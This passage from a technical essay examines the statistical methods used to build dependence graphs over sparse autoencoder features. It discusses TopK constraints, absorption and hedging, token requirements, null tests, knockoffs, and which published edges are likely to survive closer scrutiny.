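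Pseudo-likelihood, which Bhalla and colleagues use, handles this differently but no better. It predicts each feature from all the others, so it can use the fact that exactly $k$ features fire. If every coupling is $-c$ and every field is $c(k-\tfrac12)$, the log odds that a feature fires are $c/2$ when $k-1$ others fire and $-c/2$ when $k$ do. Prediction becomes perfect as $c$ grows, so without a penalty the couplings all diverge to minus infinity together. The fixed count therefore biases the couplings towards mutual exclusion, which makes it unsafe to interpret a group of features from the signs of its couplings.

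Microbiome researchers know a close relative of this problem. Because proportions add up to one, each proportion's covariances with the others must sum to minus its own variance. The firing indicators obey the same rule when their total is fixed at $k$. Log-ratios keep only the comparisons that the constraint leaves meaningful. The counterpart for couplings is a comparison among four features,

$$J_{ij}+J_{lm}-J_{im}-J_{lj},$$

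which no such shift can change.

How much the constraint matters depends on how many features the graph leaves out. Suppose a TopK SAE with $p$ features activated a random $k$ of them on every token. Any two indicators would have a correlation of $-1/(p-1)$, which is a negligible −0.002 for 512 features. But in a linear graph over the indicators that omits $m$ features, every remaining pair would have a partial correlation of $-1/(m+1)$. This is −0.5 when the graph omits one feature but only −0.01 when it omits 99, so the constraint can be ignored when the graph covers a small part of a large dictionary.

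The synthetic experiments by Bhalla and colleagues used TopK and included all 512 features, so this problem applies to them. The blocks in their coupling matrices are still informative, because blocks are differences between couplings. Their chart of how SAEs move between capture, shattering and dilution is also safe, because it depends on how many features represent a manifold and how widely each one responds, not on signs.

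Their Llama experiment used BatchTopK, which relaxes the constraint almost completely because the number of firing features can vary by token. Adding $c$ to every coupling would then make tokens with many firing features more probable. That change can be tested against the data, so the couplings have a zero point again. A researcher with a TopK SAE could get the same benefit by replacing the top-$k$ rule with a fixed threshold before building the graph, though reconstruction would be somewhat worse.

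Positivity still fails for any SAE with more features than the activation vector has entries. In the two-entry example, let each feature fire when its pre-activation exceeds 1. If the features for $x_1$ and $x_2$ both fire, the one for $x_1+x_2$ must fire too. Each fixed threshold divides the space of activation vectors with a flat boundary, and 131,072 such boundaries in 4,608 dimensions create fewer than $2^{29{,}000}$ regions, so most of the $2^{131{,}072}$ conceivable firing patterns can't occur. The theorem therefore doesn't justify fitted couplings, though they may still be useful.

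### "Given all the rest" when the rest nearly settles the answer

The same geometry affects the activation graph. Every activation in a layer is a function of one activation vector, and the encoder adds no noise. In the LessWrong graph's SAE, about 134 features fire on an average token. Each of their activations gives one exact linear equation for the activation vector, and each of the roughly 130,900 silent features adds an inequality, since its pre-activation must lie below its threshold. The equations alone leave most of the 4,608 dimensions undetermined. The inequalities restrict the vector further, but how much they do so in real SAEs has to be measured. Even so, the reconstructions are usually good, and Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activation vectors.

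A feature loses its edges if the other features completely determine it, just as it would if one of them were an exact duplicate. A few hundred loosely related features could together determine it.

Near-determination can do the reverse and create strong edges between unrelated features. Return to $x_1$, $x_2$ and a third variable equal to their sum, but add noise of variance $\delta$ to the third, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ each having variance 1. The partial correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is now

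$$-\frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ it is −0.99, and without the third variable it is zero. In a dictionary with many near-redundant features, a small change in which features are present could add or remove edges in this way throughout the graph.

Published graphs are probably more stable than this suggests, because a lasso keeps only a few neighbours for each feature and does not really condition on the other 131,000. But this means that changing the penalty changes which features an edge is conditional on, as well as how precisely the edge is estimated.

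### Edges that belong to the dictionary

Even a perfectly estimated edge only connects SAE features, and a feature may not correspond to anything the language model uses as a unit. Three well-known SAE behaviors also add dependence between features.

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose the legal-text feature C splits into one feature for contracts and another for court rulings. Before the split, the graph had two edges, A–C and C–B. Afterwards, A and B each have an edge to both new features, which also share an edge because they never fire together. The graph now has five edges, although neither the language model nor the text has changed.

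Absorption can reverse the sign of a link. It happens when one concept implies another, as being about New York implies being about a US city. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a feature for US cities that arbitrarily fails to fire on New York and Detroit, where city-specific features fire instead. To see why training favours this, let the general concept have direction $u$ and the specific one direction $v$, both of length one and at right angles. An SAE can use these weights:

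| | Encoder direction | Dictionary direction |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $u-v$ | $u$ |
| Specific feature | $v$ | $u+v$ |

When only the general concept is present, the activation vector is $u$, and the general feature reconstructs it with activation 1. When the specific concept is also present, the vector is $u+v$. The general feature's pre-activation is then $1-1=0$, so it is inactive, and the specific feature alone reconstructs $u+v$. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and the second uses one active feature instead of two, which a sparsity penalty encourages.

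Suppose a general concept occurs on 1% of tokens, and a specific concept that implies it occurs on 0.2%. Indicators for the two concepts have a correlation of 0.45, but their features never fire together. If the features were independent, they would be expected to fire together 16 times in a million tokens, so the absence of any joint firings is enough evidence for an Ising model to add a negative edge, even though one concept implies the other.

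Absorption can also be partial. If the general feature's encoder direction is $u-0.4v$ and the specific feature's dictionary direction is $v+0.4u$, the reconstruction is again perfect and both features fire together, but the general one has an activation of 0.6 instead of 1. A hurdle model would correctly find that the general feature's magnitude depends on the specific feature, even though the language model's representation contains the same amount of $u$ whether or not the specific feature fires.

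Chanin and colleagues describe the third habit, hedging, which happens when a dictionary is too small to represent a concept that is correlated with one it does represent. The SAE then mixes some of the missing concept into the existing feature, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing only one well. In their toy models with a single feature, a missing concept that implied the represented one entered the feature with about a quarter of its weight, an anti-correlated concept entered with a negative weight, and an independent concept did not enter.

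When two features share a common cause that is missing from the graph, an edge appears between them even without hedging. Hedging can strengthen that edge by adding the missing concept to both features' encoders, so that each feature partly detects it.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 features to each, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and a copy without the additions. They then measured how far the old dictionary directions had moved along the new ones, beyond a random-direction baseline. This movement was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it never reached zero, even at 65,536. Adding features therefore changes the existing ones, which can change an edge between two of them. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries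 of increasing size to prevent absorption, but they show more hedging.

Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the cases in which a feature stops firing when an adjective is added, because Matryoshka SAEs lose features at similar rates. They also tested whether interference, the overlap between directions that appears in the formula for $z_a$, could be the cause by adding random dictionary directions to the activation vector. In some layers of the Gemma models, a comparable share of features stopped firing, but that share didn't follow the same trend with depth. Whatever the cause, a firing graph could contain a negative link between features for objects and features for their colours, even though the concepts are compatible.

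This matters most when someone retrains the SAE. Wieciech and colleagues note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features. An edge can recur only if both of its features do. If 60% of features had a counterpart in the second SAE, independently of which features share edges, only 36% of edges could be compared. Absorption or hedging may also have changed which inputs activate the matched features.

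The 30 resamples in *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* all use one SAE, so they can't detect any of these effects. An edge created by absorption would recur in every resample, because it is a real and stable property of that SAE's dictionary. The direct check is to train several SAEs on the same activation vectors, match their features, and count the edges that reappear between matched pairs. Comparing groups of features would probably show more agreement than comparing single edges, because Bhalla and colleagues found that groups are more consistent across SAEs than individual features.

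The edges a dictionary creates are useful for studying how features split and merge, which is one use that *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* proposes for its graphs. But an edge needs to persist when the autoencoder is retrained before it can be presented as a fact about the language model.

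## How many tokens an edge needs, and what the null tests control

Even with a fixed dictionary, researchers must estimate any of the four graphs from a finite number of tokens. Rare features provide very little information about some kinds of edge.

### Counting joint firings

If two features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and are independent, they fire together on average on one token in a million. Over $n$ independent tokens, the chance of seeing no joint firing is about $e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$, which drops below 5% at about 3 million tokens. With fewer tokens, the absence of joint firings is not significant evidence at the 5% level that the features exclude each other.

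Testing all 8.6 billion feature pairs requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a pair's p-value must fall below $5.8\times10^{-12}$. That takes about 26 million tokens.

| | Each feature fires on 1% of tokens | Each feature fires on 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Joint firings per million tokens if independent | 100 | 1 |
| Tokens needed to detect complete exclusion, one pair tested | 30,000 | 3 million |
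| The same, with Bonferroni over all pairs | 260,000 | 26 million |
| Smallest overlap detectable in a million tokens, with Bonferroni | 1.8% of each feature's firings | 1.4% of each feature's firings |

Co-firing is far easier to detect than exclusion. In a million tokens, each of the rarer features fires about 1,000 times, and 14 joint firings are enough to pass the corrected test. Partial exclusion is harder to detect than complete exclusion. If two of these features fire together half as often as chance predicts, detecting it takes about 12 million tokens when testing one pair and 150 million when testing all pairs.

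Conditioning can reduce the number of tokens needed to detect exclusion. Suppose both features fire only where a broad feature C fires, C fires on 1% of tokens, and each of the two fires on a tenth of C's tokens. Independence given C then predicts 100 joint firings per million tokens, compared with one under unconditional independence. If the graph includes C, 30,000 tokens are therefore enough to test a single pair, a hundredth of the number needed without C.

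Some researchers drop the rarest features before building a graph. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) discards features that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples, because conditional probabilities involving them are unreliable. Twenty firings of a child feature are enough to estimate roughly how often its parent is on at the same time. But they can't show that two features this rare exclude each other, since even independent features at that limit would fire together only about once in 600 million samples.

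### Exclusion in a linear graph

Linear graphs have an additional problem with exclusion. If two on/off features each fire at rate $p$ and never together, their correlation is

$$-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Two features that never fire together have a correlation of about −0.01 if each fires 1% of the time, and about −0.001 if each fires 0.1% of the time. If the magnitudes have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the correlation at 1% shrinks to −0.005. By contrast, two features that always fire together with proportional strengths have a correlation of 1. When the correlation is −0.01, knowing that one feature fired rules out the other, but predicting one linearly from the other reduces the squared error by only 0.01%.

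A lasso penalty will usually remove such an edge. With a million tokens and 131,000 features, the theoretical scale $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, where $p$ is now the number of features, is about 0.0034. A penalty of that size on standardised activations would keep a lone correlation of −0.01 and remove one of −0.001. Reducing the scale to 0.001 would take about 12 million tokens. An Ising coupling has no such lower limit, because it tends to minus infinity when two features never fire together, but the evidence for it still comes from the same few expected joint firings.

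Mutual exclusion between features is easier to see in a linear graph when the features share a parent. The two narrow features that each cover a tenth of C's tokens have a partial correlation of −0.11 given an on/off C.

### What shuffling each feature separately tests

The legal-text features A and B show why the shuffled null runs in the LessWrong study can't separate direct edges from indirect ones. In a million tokens, A and B fire together about 2,500 times, compared with about 25 times after shuffling. A comparison with the shuffled data therefore counts any A–B edge as a real discovery, whether direct or indirect.

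The general reason is that a uniform shuffle also destroys any association that two variables have because of a third (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*). So the study's estimated false discovery rate of 3.5% covers only edges between features with no relationship at all. The lasso may well have removed most indirect edges, but the shuffled data can't confirm this.

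*Panning for Gold* (2016) objects to the same substitution in genetics, where researchers often test whether each gene variant is associated with a disease instead of whether it helps predict the disease once the other variants are known. Many of the variants found this way have no influence on the disease. Researchers can defend them as markers of a nearby variant that does, but then the false discovery rate no longer measures how often the reported findings are wrong. A feature graph with a shuffled null has the same problem when its edges are presented as direct links.

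### Nulls that keep the other features in place

A better null breaks the link between two features while preserving each one's relationship with the rest. If C were the only other feature, one could shuffle A's activations among the tokens where C fires and, separately, among the remaining tokens. The shuffled data would again contain about 2,500 joint firings of A and B, and the test would correctly find no edge between them. This fails with 131,000 other features because hardly any two tokens match on all of them, which leaves almost no activations to swap. Berrett and colleagues note that this problem arises in high-dimensional data even when every variable is discrete.

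*Panning for Gold* introduced the conditional randomisation test, which replaces exact matches with a model. For an edge between features $a$ and $b$, the test works as follows.

1. Estimate the distribution of $a$ given all the other features except $b$.
2. Draw a new value of $a$ for every token from that distribution, without looking at $b$.
3. Recompute the strength of the link between $a$ and $b$, and repeat with $M$ sets of new values.
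4. Report the p-value, which is one plus the number of artificial links at least as strong as the real one, divided by $M+1$.

With $M$ artificial datasets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(M+1)$, so a Bonferroni test of all pairs would need more than 170 billion datasets per pair. The method suits a shortlist of edges better. For 302 edges, about 6,000 datasets per edge would be enough, provided the researcher chooses the edges on one set of documents and tests them on another.

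Berrett and colleagues propose a variant that rearranges the real values of $a$ instead of drawing new ones, giving more probability to arrangements that fit the other features. This suits SAE features because it preserves the exact number of firings and their magnitudes. They prove that when the estimated distribution is slightly wrong, the worst-case rise in false positives is no larger than for the original test.

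Another option is to fit an Ising or hurdle model with the tested edge forced to zero, generate artificial tokens from it, and run the whole pipeline on them, including the screen and the choice of penalty. The share of runs that produce the edge anyway estimates its false-positive rate. This estimate depends on how well the model fits. If features A and B each fire only when the same two other features are both active, and the model fails to capture that, the artificial data will lack the resulting indirect association between A and B, and the A–B edge will look real.

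### Knockoffs, and the one study that used them on SAE features

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate for many variables at once. The method gives each predictor an artificial copy, built without using the outcome. Swapping any predictors with their copies must leave the joint distribution of the predictors and copies unchanged. A regression on both sets then scores the importance of each variable. A predictor with no direct link to the outcome is equally likely to score above or below its copy, so the number of predictors that score well below their copies estimates how many score well above them by chance.

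In the legal-text example, flipping a fair coin on each of C's tokens and putting zeros everywhere else gives a valid copy of B. This copy fires together with A as often as B does, so B has no advantage over the copy and gets no edge to A.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, a small language model. It kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and used them to predict whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected 129 features.

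The guarantee requires the true joint distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar used a Gaussian with the same estimated covariances. Enkhbayar lists as a contribution that the method does not assume normality, which is true of the general theory but not of these copies. Gaussian copies are often negative and almost never exactly zero, unlike the features. The study also tested features against a sentiment label, so it provides no direct evidence about edges between features. The results also don't establish the paper's suggestion that the other 383 features are noise, because a feature can miss the threshold simply for lack of data.

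The Gaussian assumption can let a false edge through. In the earlier case, variation in C's magnitude gives A and B a false partial correlation. A Gaussian copy of B is a weighted sum of the original features plus independent noise, so its population coefficient is zero in a linear regression for A that already includes B and C. B keeps its false coefficient and therefore scores higher than its copy. The coin-flip copy would have prevented this because, by symmetry, it would get the same coefficient as B.

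Gaussian copies sometimes work on data that are far from Gaussian. *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019) used them on variables that were almost always −2, 0 or 2, and the false discovery rate stayed close to its target. But those variables were rounded versions of a true Gaussian, and they were less sparse than autoencoder features that are zero 99.9% of the time. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) explains that copies built from an estimated distribution are only approximate controls, so the false discovery rate can exceed its target.

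Other versions come closer to what a feature graph needs:

- *GGM knockoff filter* (2019) controls the false discovery rate over the edges of a whole graph. It needs twice as many observations as variables, or about 262,000 tokens for 131,000 features, which is easy to collect. It also needs Gaussian data.
- *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) builds copies for microbiome and single-cell counts from zero-inflated distributions joined by a Gaussian copula. The zeros are then realistic, though a copula would still struggle with narrow features nested inside a broad one.
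- *Penalized polytomous ordinal logistic regression using cumulative logits* (2018) infers a microbiome network with copies made by swapping whole rows of the predictor table. The copies keep their relationships with each other but lose their relationships with the original predictors. An indirect predictor can still beat such a copy, so this null has much the same weakness as a full shuffle.

### Rejecting every null is not enough

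*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) examines what passing a null test establishes. The paper uses an example from physics to show why such controls are necessary. A simplified model of a system should be able to predict its own future, but a model that maps every state to zero does this perfectly and describes nothing. This zero model passed the standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

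The paper's SAE experiment shows why null controls are insufficient. Researchers often name a feature after a token that is unusually common where the feature fires. In the experiment, a name passed if the token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere in the data, and all 16 artificial features that should have failed this test did. The next step was to remove each real feature's contribution from the language model and check whether predictions of the named token worsened more than other predictions. They did for 45% of 405 strongly enriched features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

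So the names were informative, but this intervention did not support more than half of them. Some of the failures probably came from the intervention test itself. Switching features on where they were normally silent supported 65% of the names, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The experimenters also used only a small set of artificial features, which they chose themselves. For a graph, too, rejecting noise is not enough to support an interpretation. Beating a null rules out only the kinds of artefact that the null produces, and shuffling does not produce indirect edges, so a shuffled null cannot rule them out.

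### Tokens from one document are not separate observations

All the token counts so far assume independent tokens, but tokens within a document are strongly dependent. For example, a document about contracts keeps using legal language. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the usual SAE training objective also assumes that features are independent across positions. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measured how long a feature's signal lasts in two language models and two SAE designs, and found that it faded more slowly in natural documents than in control text that kept sentences intact but broke up the documents. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes correlations between activations at different positions to latent features that occur at both positions more often than chance would predict.

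When firings cluster within documents, unrelated features can fire together many times by chance. Suppose two unrelated features each occur in 1% of documents and fire on 10% of the tokens there, so each fires on 0.1% of all tokens. A sample of a million tokens contains 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The expected number of joint firings is one, the same as if the tokens were independent. But about 90% of samples contain no document with both features, and so have no joint firings. Nearly all the others contain one such document, with about ten joint firings. If the tokens were independent, only about one in nine million samples would have ten or more.

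Clustering therefore creates false positive edges and hides real exclusion. In this example, finding no joint firings becomes significant at the 5% level only after 30 million tokens, ten times the earlier figure, or about 260 million with a Bonferroni correction.

Word counts in corpus linguistics have the same problem. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* finds that tests that treat the words in a text as independent give many false positives, and proposes resampling whole texts instead. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) finds that rarer words generally cluster more, whereas the bootstrapping paper finds both clustered and evenly spread words at all frequencies. If features follow the Russian pattern, clustering reduces the effective sample size by the largest proportion for the rarest features.

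Resampling should draw whole documents. A shuffle should move a feature's entire run of activations from one document to another, which preserves the bursts. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the bursts and makes chance overlaps look rarer than they are. Alternatively, taking a single token from each document removes the dependence within documents, but it requires running the language model on much more text.

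### Stability is not correctness

Resampling measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, so an estimator that is wrong in the same way every time will look stable. With a million independent tokens, the false partial correlation of 0.33 between A and B, from the case where C's magnitudes vary, would be more than 300 standard errors from zero. It would recur in nearly every resample, while a weak direct link might appear in only a few.

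Recurrence also depends on how often the features fire. The LessWrong study lists 200 activation samples per feature. If that means 200 tokens per resample, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens does not fire at all in 82% of resamples. If two such features each fire once in a resample, on the same token, their sample correlation is exactly 1, which would explain why shuffled data produced so many one-off edges. A feature would have to fire on about 2% of tokens to have an even chance of appearing in all 30 resamples. The most stable edges would then have to join very common features. The groups that the study found among those edges, such as possessive pronouns and forms of "to be", do consist of such features.

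### No test works without assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when the conditioning variables are continuous, no useful test of conditional independence can work without a model of the activations. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which two variables are independent given the others, then it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given the others. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. Plain independence is different, because shuffling always gives a valid test, and some such tests have real power.

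*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a variable C whose thirtieth decimal digit is added to both A and B. A and B look strongly dependent and C looks irrelevant, but C completely explains their association. For any dependence that a test can detect, there is a conditionally independent case like this one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

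The theorem needs continuous conditioning variables, so strictly it covers neither on/off data nor SAE activations, which can be computed from only countably many texts. But *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that the difficulty depends on how often the same conditioning values recur. If they almost never do, a test that is valid for all discrete conditioning variables has almost no power. This applies to the firing pattern of 131,000 features, which almost never repeats.

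A weaker requirement is that the false-positive rate for each distribution settle at 5% as the sample grows, even if some distributions need much larger samples than others. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that every test meeting this requirement still has almost no power against some dependent distributions, however large the sample. Such tests can still reliably detect any dependence above a chosen strength. Without further assumptions, a missing edge can therefore at best mean that any dependence is weak by some stated measure.

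Each method gets its power from an assumption that rules out the awkward cases.

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Linear graph, read as conditional independence | For each pair, at least one feature's expected activation is linear in the others, and no dependence averages out to zero. |
| Latent graph | A Gaussian copula lies behind the activations. |
| Firing graph from an Ising model | Features interact only in pairs. |
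| Activation graph from a hurdle model | Features interact only in pairs, and magnitudes are normal given the other features. |
| Conditional randomisation or knockoffs | The researcher knows the relevant distribution of the features. |
| Generalised covariance measure | A regression can learn both features' expected activations accurately. |

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to find a variable's neighbours without explicitly modelling the distribution. The theorems still apply, so the method's reliability depends on how well the networks learn the data.

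Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which may be the most practical check for a shortlist of feature edges. It predicts each of the two features from all the remaining features with any regression method, multiplies the two residuals on every token, and tests whether the average product differs from zero. The regressions can be nonlinear, so they can fit the steps and conjunctions that create false edges in a linear graph. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true expected activations, shrinks faster than $1/n$. According to He and colleagues, errors in such regressions are the main cause of false positives in a broader family of tests that nearly includes this one.

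Like partial correlation, the measure misses dependence that averages out to zero. It also relies on the average product being approximately normally distributed, which is doubtful when the features fire together only a few times in the sample.

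## Which published edges survive

No published study appears to have fitted several of the four models to the same SAE features. The closest, by Bhalla and colleagues, compares five similarity measures on nine features, but only one measure, the Ising coupling, adjusts for other features. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from how each model works and how each study collected its data. They assume a graph over at most a few hundred features, because the latent graph of a full dictionary is empty.

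| Kind of edge | Linear graph | Latent graph | Firing graph | Activation graph | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate pairs | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | High |
| Grammatical modules found in all 30 resamples | Keeps | Probably keeps some | Probably keeps some | Probably keeps some | Moderate for groups, low for single edges |
| Edges found in two to four resamples | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Low |
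| Negative couplings between tiles | Mostly loses | May reverse the sign | Keeps, given enough tokens | Keeps, given more tokens | Moderate |
| Cross-layer edges within one concept | Probably keeps | Probably keeps | Probably keeps | Probably keeps | Moderate |
| Cross-layer edges between concepts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Low |

### Near-duplicates

Most of the tiny components in *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* join features whose dictionary directions are nearly parallel. If two features fire on the same tokens with proportional strengths, each predicts the other linearly, and both their firing and their magnitudes are strongly linked. Their pre-activations are probably similar too, so all four models could plausibly join them.

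The edges weaken when a feature has more than one copy. Suppose $m$ features each carry the same signal, with variance 1, plus their own noise with a small variance $\delta$. The partial correlation of any two given the rest is

$$\frac{1}{m-1+\delta}.$$

The partial correlation between two near-duplicate features is close to 1 if they are the only two copies, but only about 0.25 if they belong to a family of five. A lasso also tends to select one or two copies out of several, and may select different ones in different resamples. Edges between pairs are therefore more likely than edges within larger families to appear in all 30 resamples, so a list of stable edges that requires this probably understates how much duplication the dictionary contains.

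### Grammatical modules and the current token

It is harder to tell whether the edges in the groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" and similar words reflect anything beyond the word being processed, because the regressions condition on other features but not on the token.

Suppose one feature fires on every possessive pronoun and another on every "her". The two are strongly dependent across a corpus. But both always fire on the token "her", and only the first fires on "his". Neither varies once we know the token, so conditioning on the token removes the edge. Many edges in the possessive-pronoun and "to be" groups would probably disappear this way.

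Explaining other edges might take more context than the current token. For example, two features for "has been" could both fire on "been" after "has" but not after "had". They would remain dependent given the current token, and become independent only given the previous token as well. The group for "which", "who" and "that" includes explanatory phrases such as "we prove that", so its features seem to depend on a wider context, and its edges have the best chance of surviving.

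This is easy to test because the words are common. If a word makes up 0.3% of the text, a million tokens contain 3,000 examples of it. Across those examples, the correlation between two features has a standard error of about 0.02 if they are independent examples.

An edge lost this way is still useful for finding redundant dictionary entries, because two features that respond to the same word are redundant whatever the reason. But it doesn't support a claim that the language model links two grammatical concepts, because the shared word already explains the edge.

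Even without the token, the four models would probably produce different individual edges within a group. A broad possessive-pronoun feature whose strength varies would create false linear edges among narrower related features. A hurdle regression that included the broad feature could remove these edges, so a module's activation graph may well be sparser than the published one.

### Edges seen in only a few resamples

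The LessWrong graph keeps every edge that appears in at least two resamples. Its estimated false discovery rate of 3.5% is an average over very different edges. Subtracting successive cumulative counts gives a separate rate for edges that appear in exactly two resamples, exactly three, and so on.

| Resamples containing the edge | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
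| Exactly 1 | 147,562 | 194,292 | 132% |
| Exactly 2 | 25,618 | 1,871 | 7.3% |
| 3 or 4 | 16,264 | 109 | 0.7% |
| 5 or more | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |

Edges seen exactly twice make up 45% of the graph, and about one in 14 of them would appear even if all features were independent. Most of the rest probably reflect direct or indirect dependence.

Low recurrence is also weak evidence against an edge. If each resample contains 200 tokens, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens appears in only about five of the 30 resamples. An edge between two perfect duplicates at that rate would recur about five times on average, so some of the strongest edges in the dictionary may be near the bottom of the list. More tokens per resample would help separate rare features from weak links.

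*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* compares general web text with biology questions, which provides another way to sort the less stable edges. An edge found in both corpora is less likely to depend on the mix of topics in either one, though it could still come from a shared word.

### Negative couplings read as tiling

Bhalla and colleagues interpret a group of negatively coupled features as tiles, each covering a different part of a manifold. The firing graph is the natural place to look for these negative edges, but the number of tokens needed to find them depends heavily on what else the graph contains.

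A graph might contain seven features, one for each day of the week. If day names make up 0.1% of tokens and each feature fires on a seventh of the day names, detecting exclusion between even one pair would take about 150 million tokens. If the graph also contains a feature that fires on every day name, one million tokens are enough, because a pair that was independent given that feature would be expected to fire together 20 times in that sample.

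The hurdle model keeps an edge if at least one entry is non-zero, so given somewhat more data it would keep these edges too. A linear graph would lose most of them, because the correlation between rare features that never fire together is close to zero.

Edges in the latent graph can have the wrong sign. For example, if the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle and each feature's pre-activation is the cosine of the angle between the current day's position and the feature's own, the pre-activations of neighbouring days have a correlation of +0.62 over the whole circle. But with a threshold above 0.90, no two features can fire together. The seven pre-activations also depend on only two coordinates, so their covariance matrix has no inverse unless the encoder adds information from outside the circle.

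A well-estimated negative coupling is therefore good evidence that two features exclude each other, but tiling is only one explanation. Absorption, competition under TopK, and topics that never share a document all produce the same pattern. Bhalla and colleagues then check whether a few principal components describe the group, which is stronger evidence of a manifold than the signs of the couplings.

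Individual edges may not survive retraining the SAE either. Bhalla and colleagues point out that one manifold has many equally valid tilings, so SAEs trained from different starting points can divide it differently. Two SAEs might both represent the days of the week well without having any matching tiles.

### Edges between layers

CircuitLasso conditions only on the other features in the earlier layer, so its edges don't belong to any of the four graphs. The closest equivalent would be a graph over the features of both layers.

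The edges most likely to survive such a refit connect versions of the same concept. Yin and colleagues found an edge in GPT-2 small from a "-self" feature in layer 10 to a feature for "himself" alone in layer 11. The residual stream carries information forward, so the two features are probably related. The edge could still shift to a different feature if layer 11 contained several similar ones.

Edges between different concepts are much less certain. The one from "hunger/thirst" to "-self", which Yin and colleagues call spurious, would probably disappear if they used individual tokens instead of sentence averages. They also describe an edge from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9 as apparently anti-causal, since people get hungry before they eat. That is a poor reason to doubt the edge, because layers follow the order of computation, and a model could easily infer hunger from words about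 food.

Yin and colleagues chose the published circuit's starting features and their parents partly because people could interpret them, so the circuit can't be used to estimate how many edges are sensible.

### Parents that fire on almost everything

Some feature hierarchies use activation coverage, the share of a child feature's firings on which its proposed parent also fires. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows that this measure fails when the parent is a dense feature that fires on most tokens, because most of the interpretable, less active features then have perfect coverage with it despite sharing no meaning.

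A parent that fires on 95% of tokens would cover about 95% of any unrelated feature's firings, so high coverage alone is not evidence of a relationship. The odds ratio between the two would be one, so none of the four graphs would join them. Their raw correlation would be zero, so a graph based on raw correlation wouldn't join them either.

Coverage can also mislead when the parent isn't dense. *Tree SAE* describes a parent whose weak activations coincide with children of quite different meanings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* found a similar failure in image models, where some learned hierarchies put unrelated concepts under one parent because they occurred together. These could be real statistical dependencies, in which case a conditional-independence graph might keep the edges, but it would be a mistake to read them as "is a kind of".

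Shen and colleagues' score for parent sets would rule out a dense parent that points in an unrelated direction. They also require the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which rules out children that merely copy a parent. Both criteria are sensible for a hierarchy, but neither tests conditional independence.

### Graphs of co-occurrence

Several well-known feature graphs were never presented as separating direct from indirect links. An early example is Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024). *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) reports that this work joined features in the same layer by Jaccard similarity and found tight communities and hub-and-spoke patterns. Jaccard similarity is the number of times both features fire divided by the number of times at least one does.

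A broad feature and its narrow relatives should form a hub with spokes, and a suitable threshold can recover that structure. In the legal-text example, A and C have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 while A and B have one of 0.33, so a threshold of 0.4 keeps exactly the right edges. But if A and B each fired on 90% of C's tokens, their similarity would be 0.82. A threshold high enough to remove that edge would also remove both true edges from the first case, so no single threshold works for a whole dictionary.

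In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) counted co-occurrence over longer stretches of text, in blocks of 256 tokens. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and counted two of its roughly 16,000 features as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 within the same block, even if never on the same token. They then clustered the features by several measures, including the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables.

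With two clusters, one contained mainly features for code and mathematics, and the other contained features for English text. Using three clusters mostly split the English features into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for long scientific papers. Li and colleagues call such clusters lobes.

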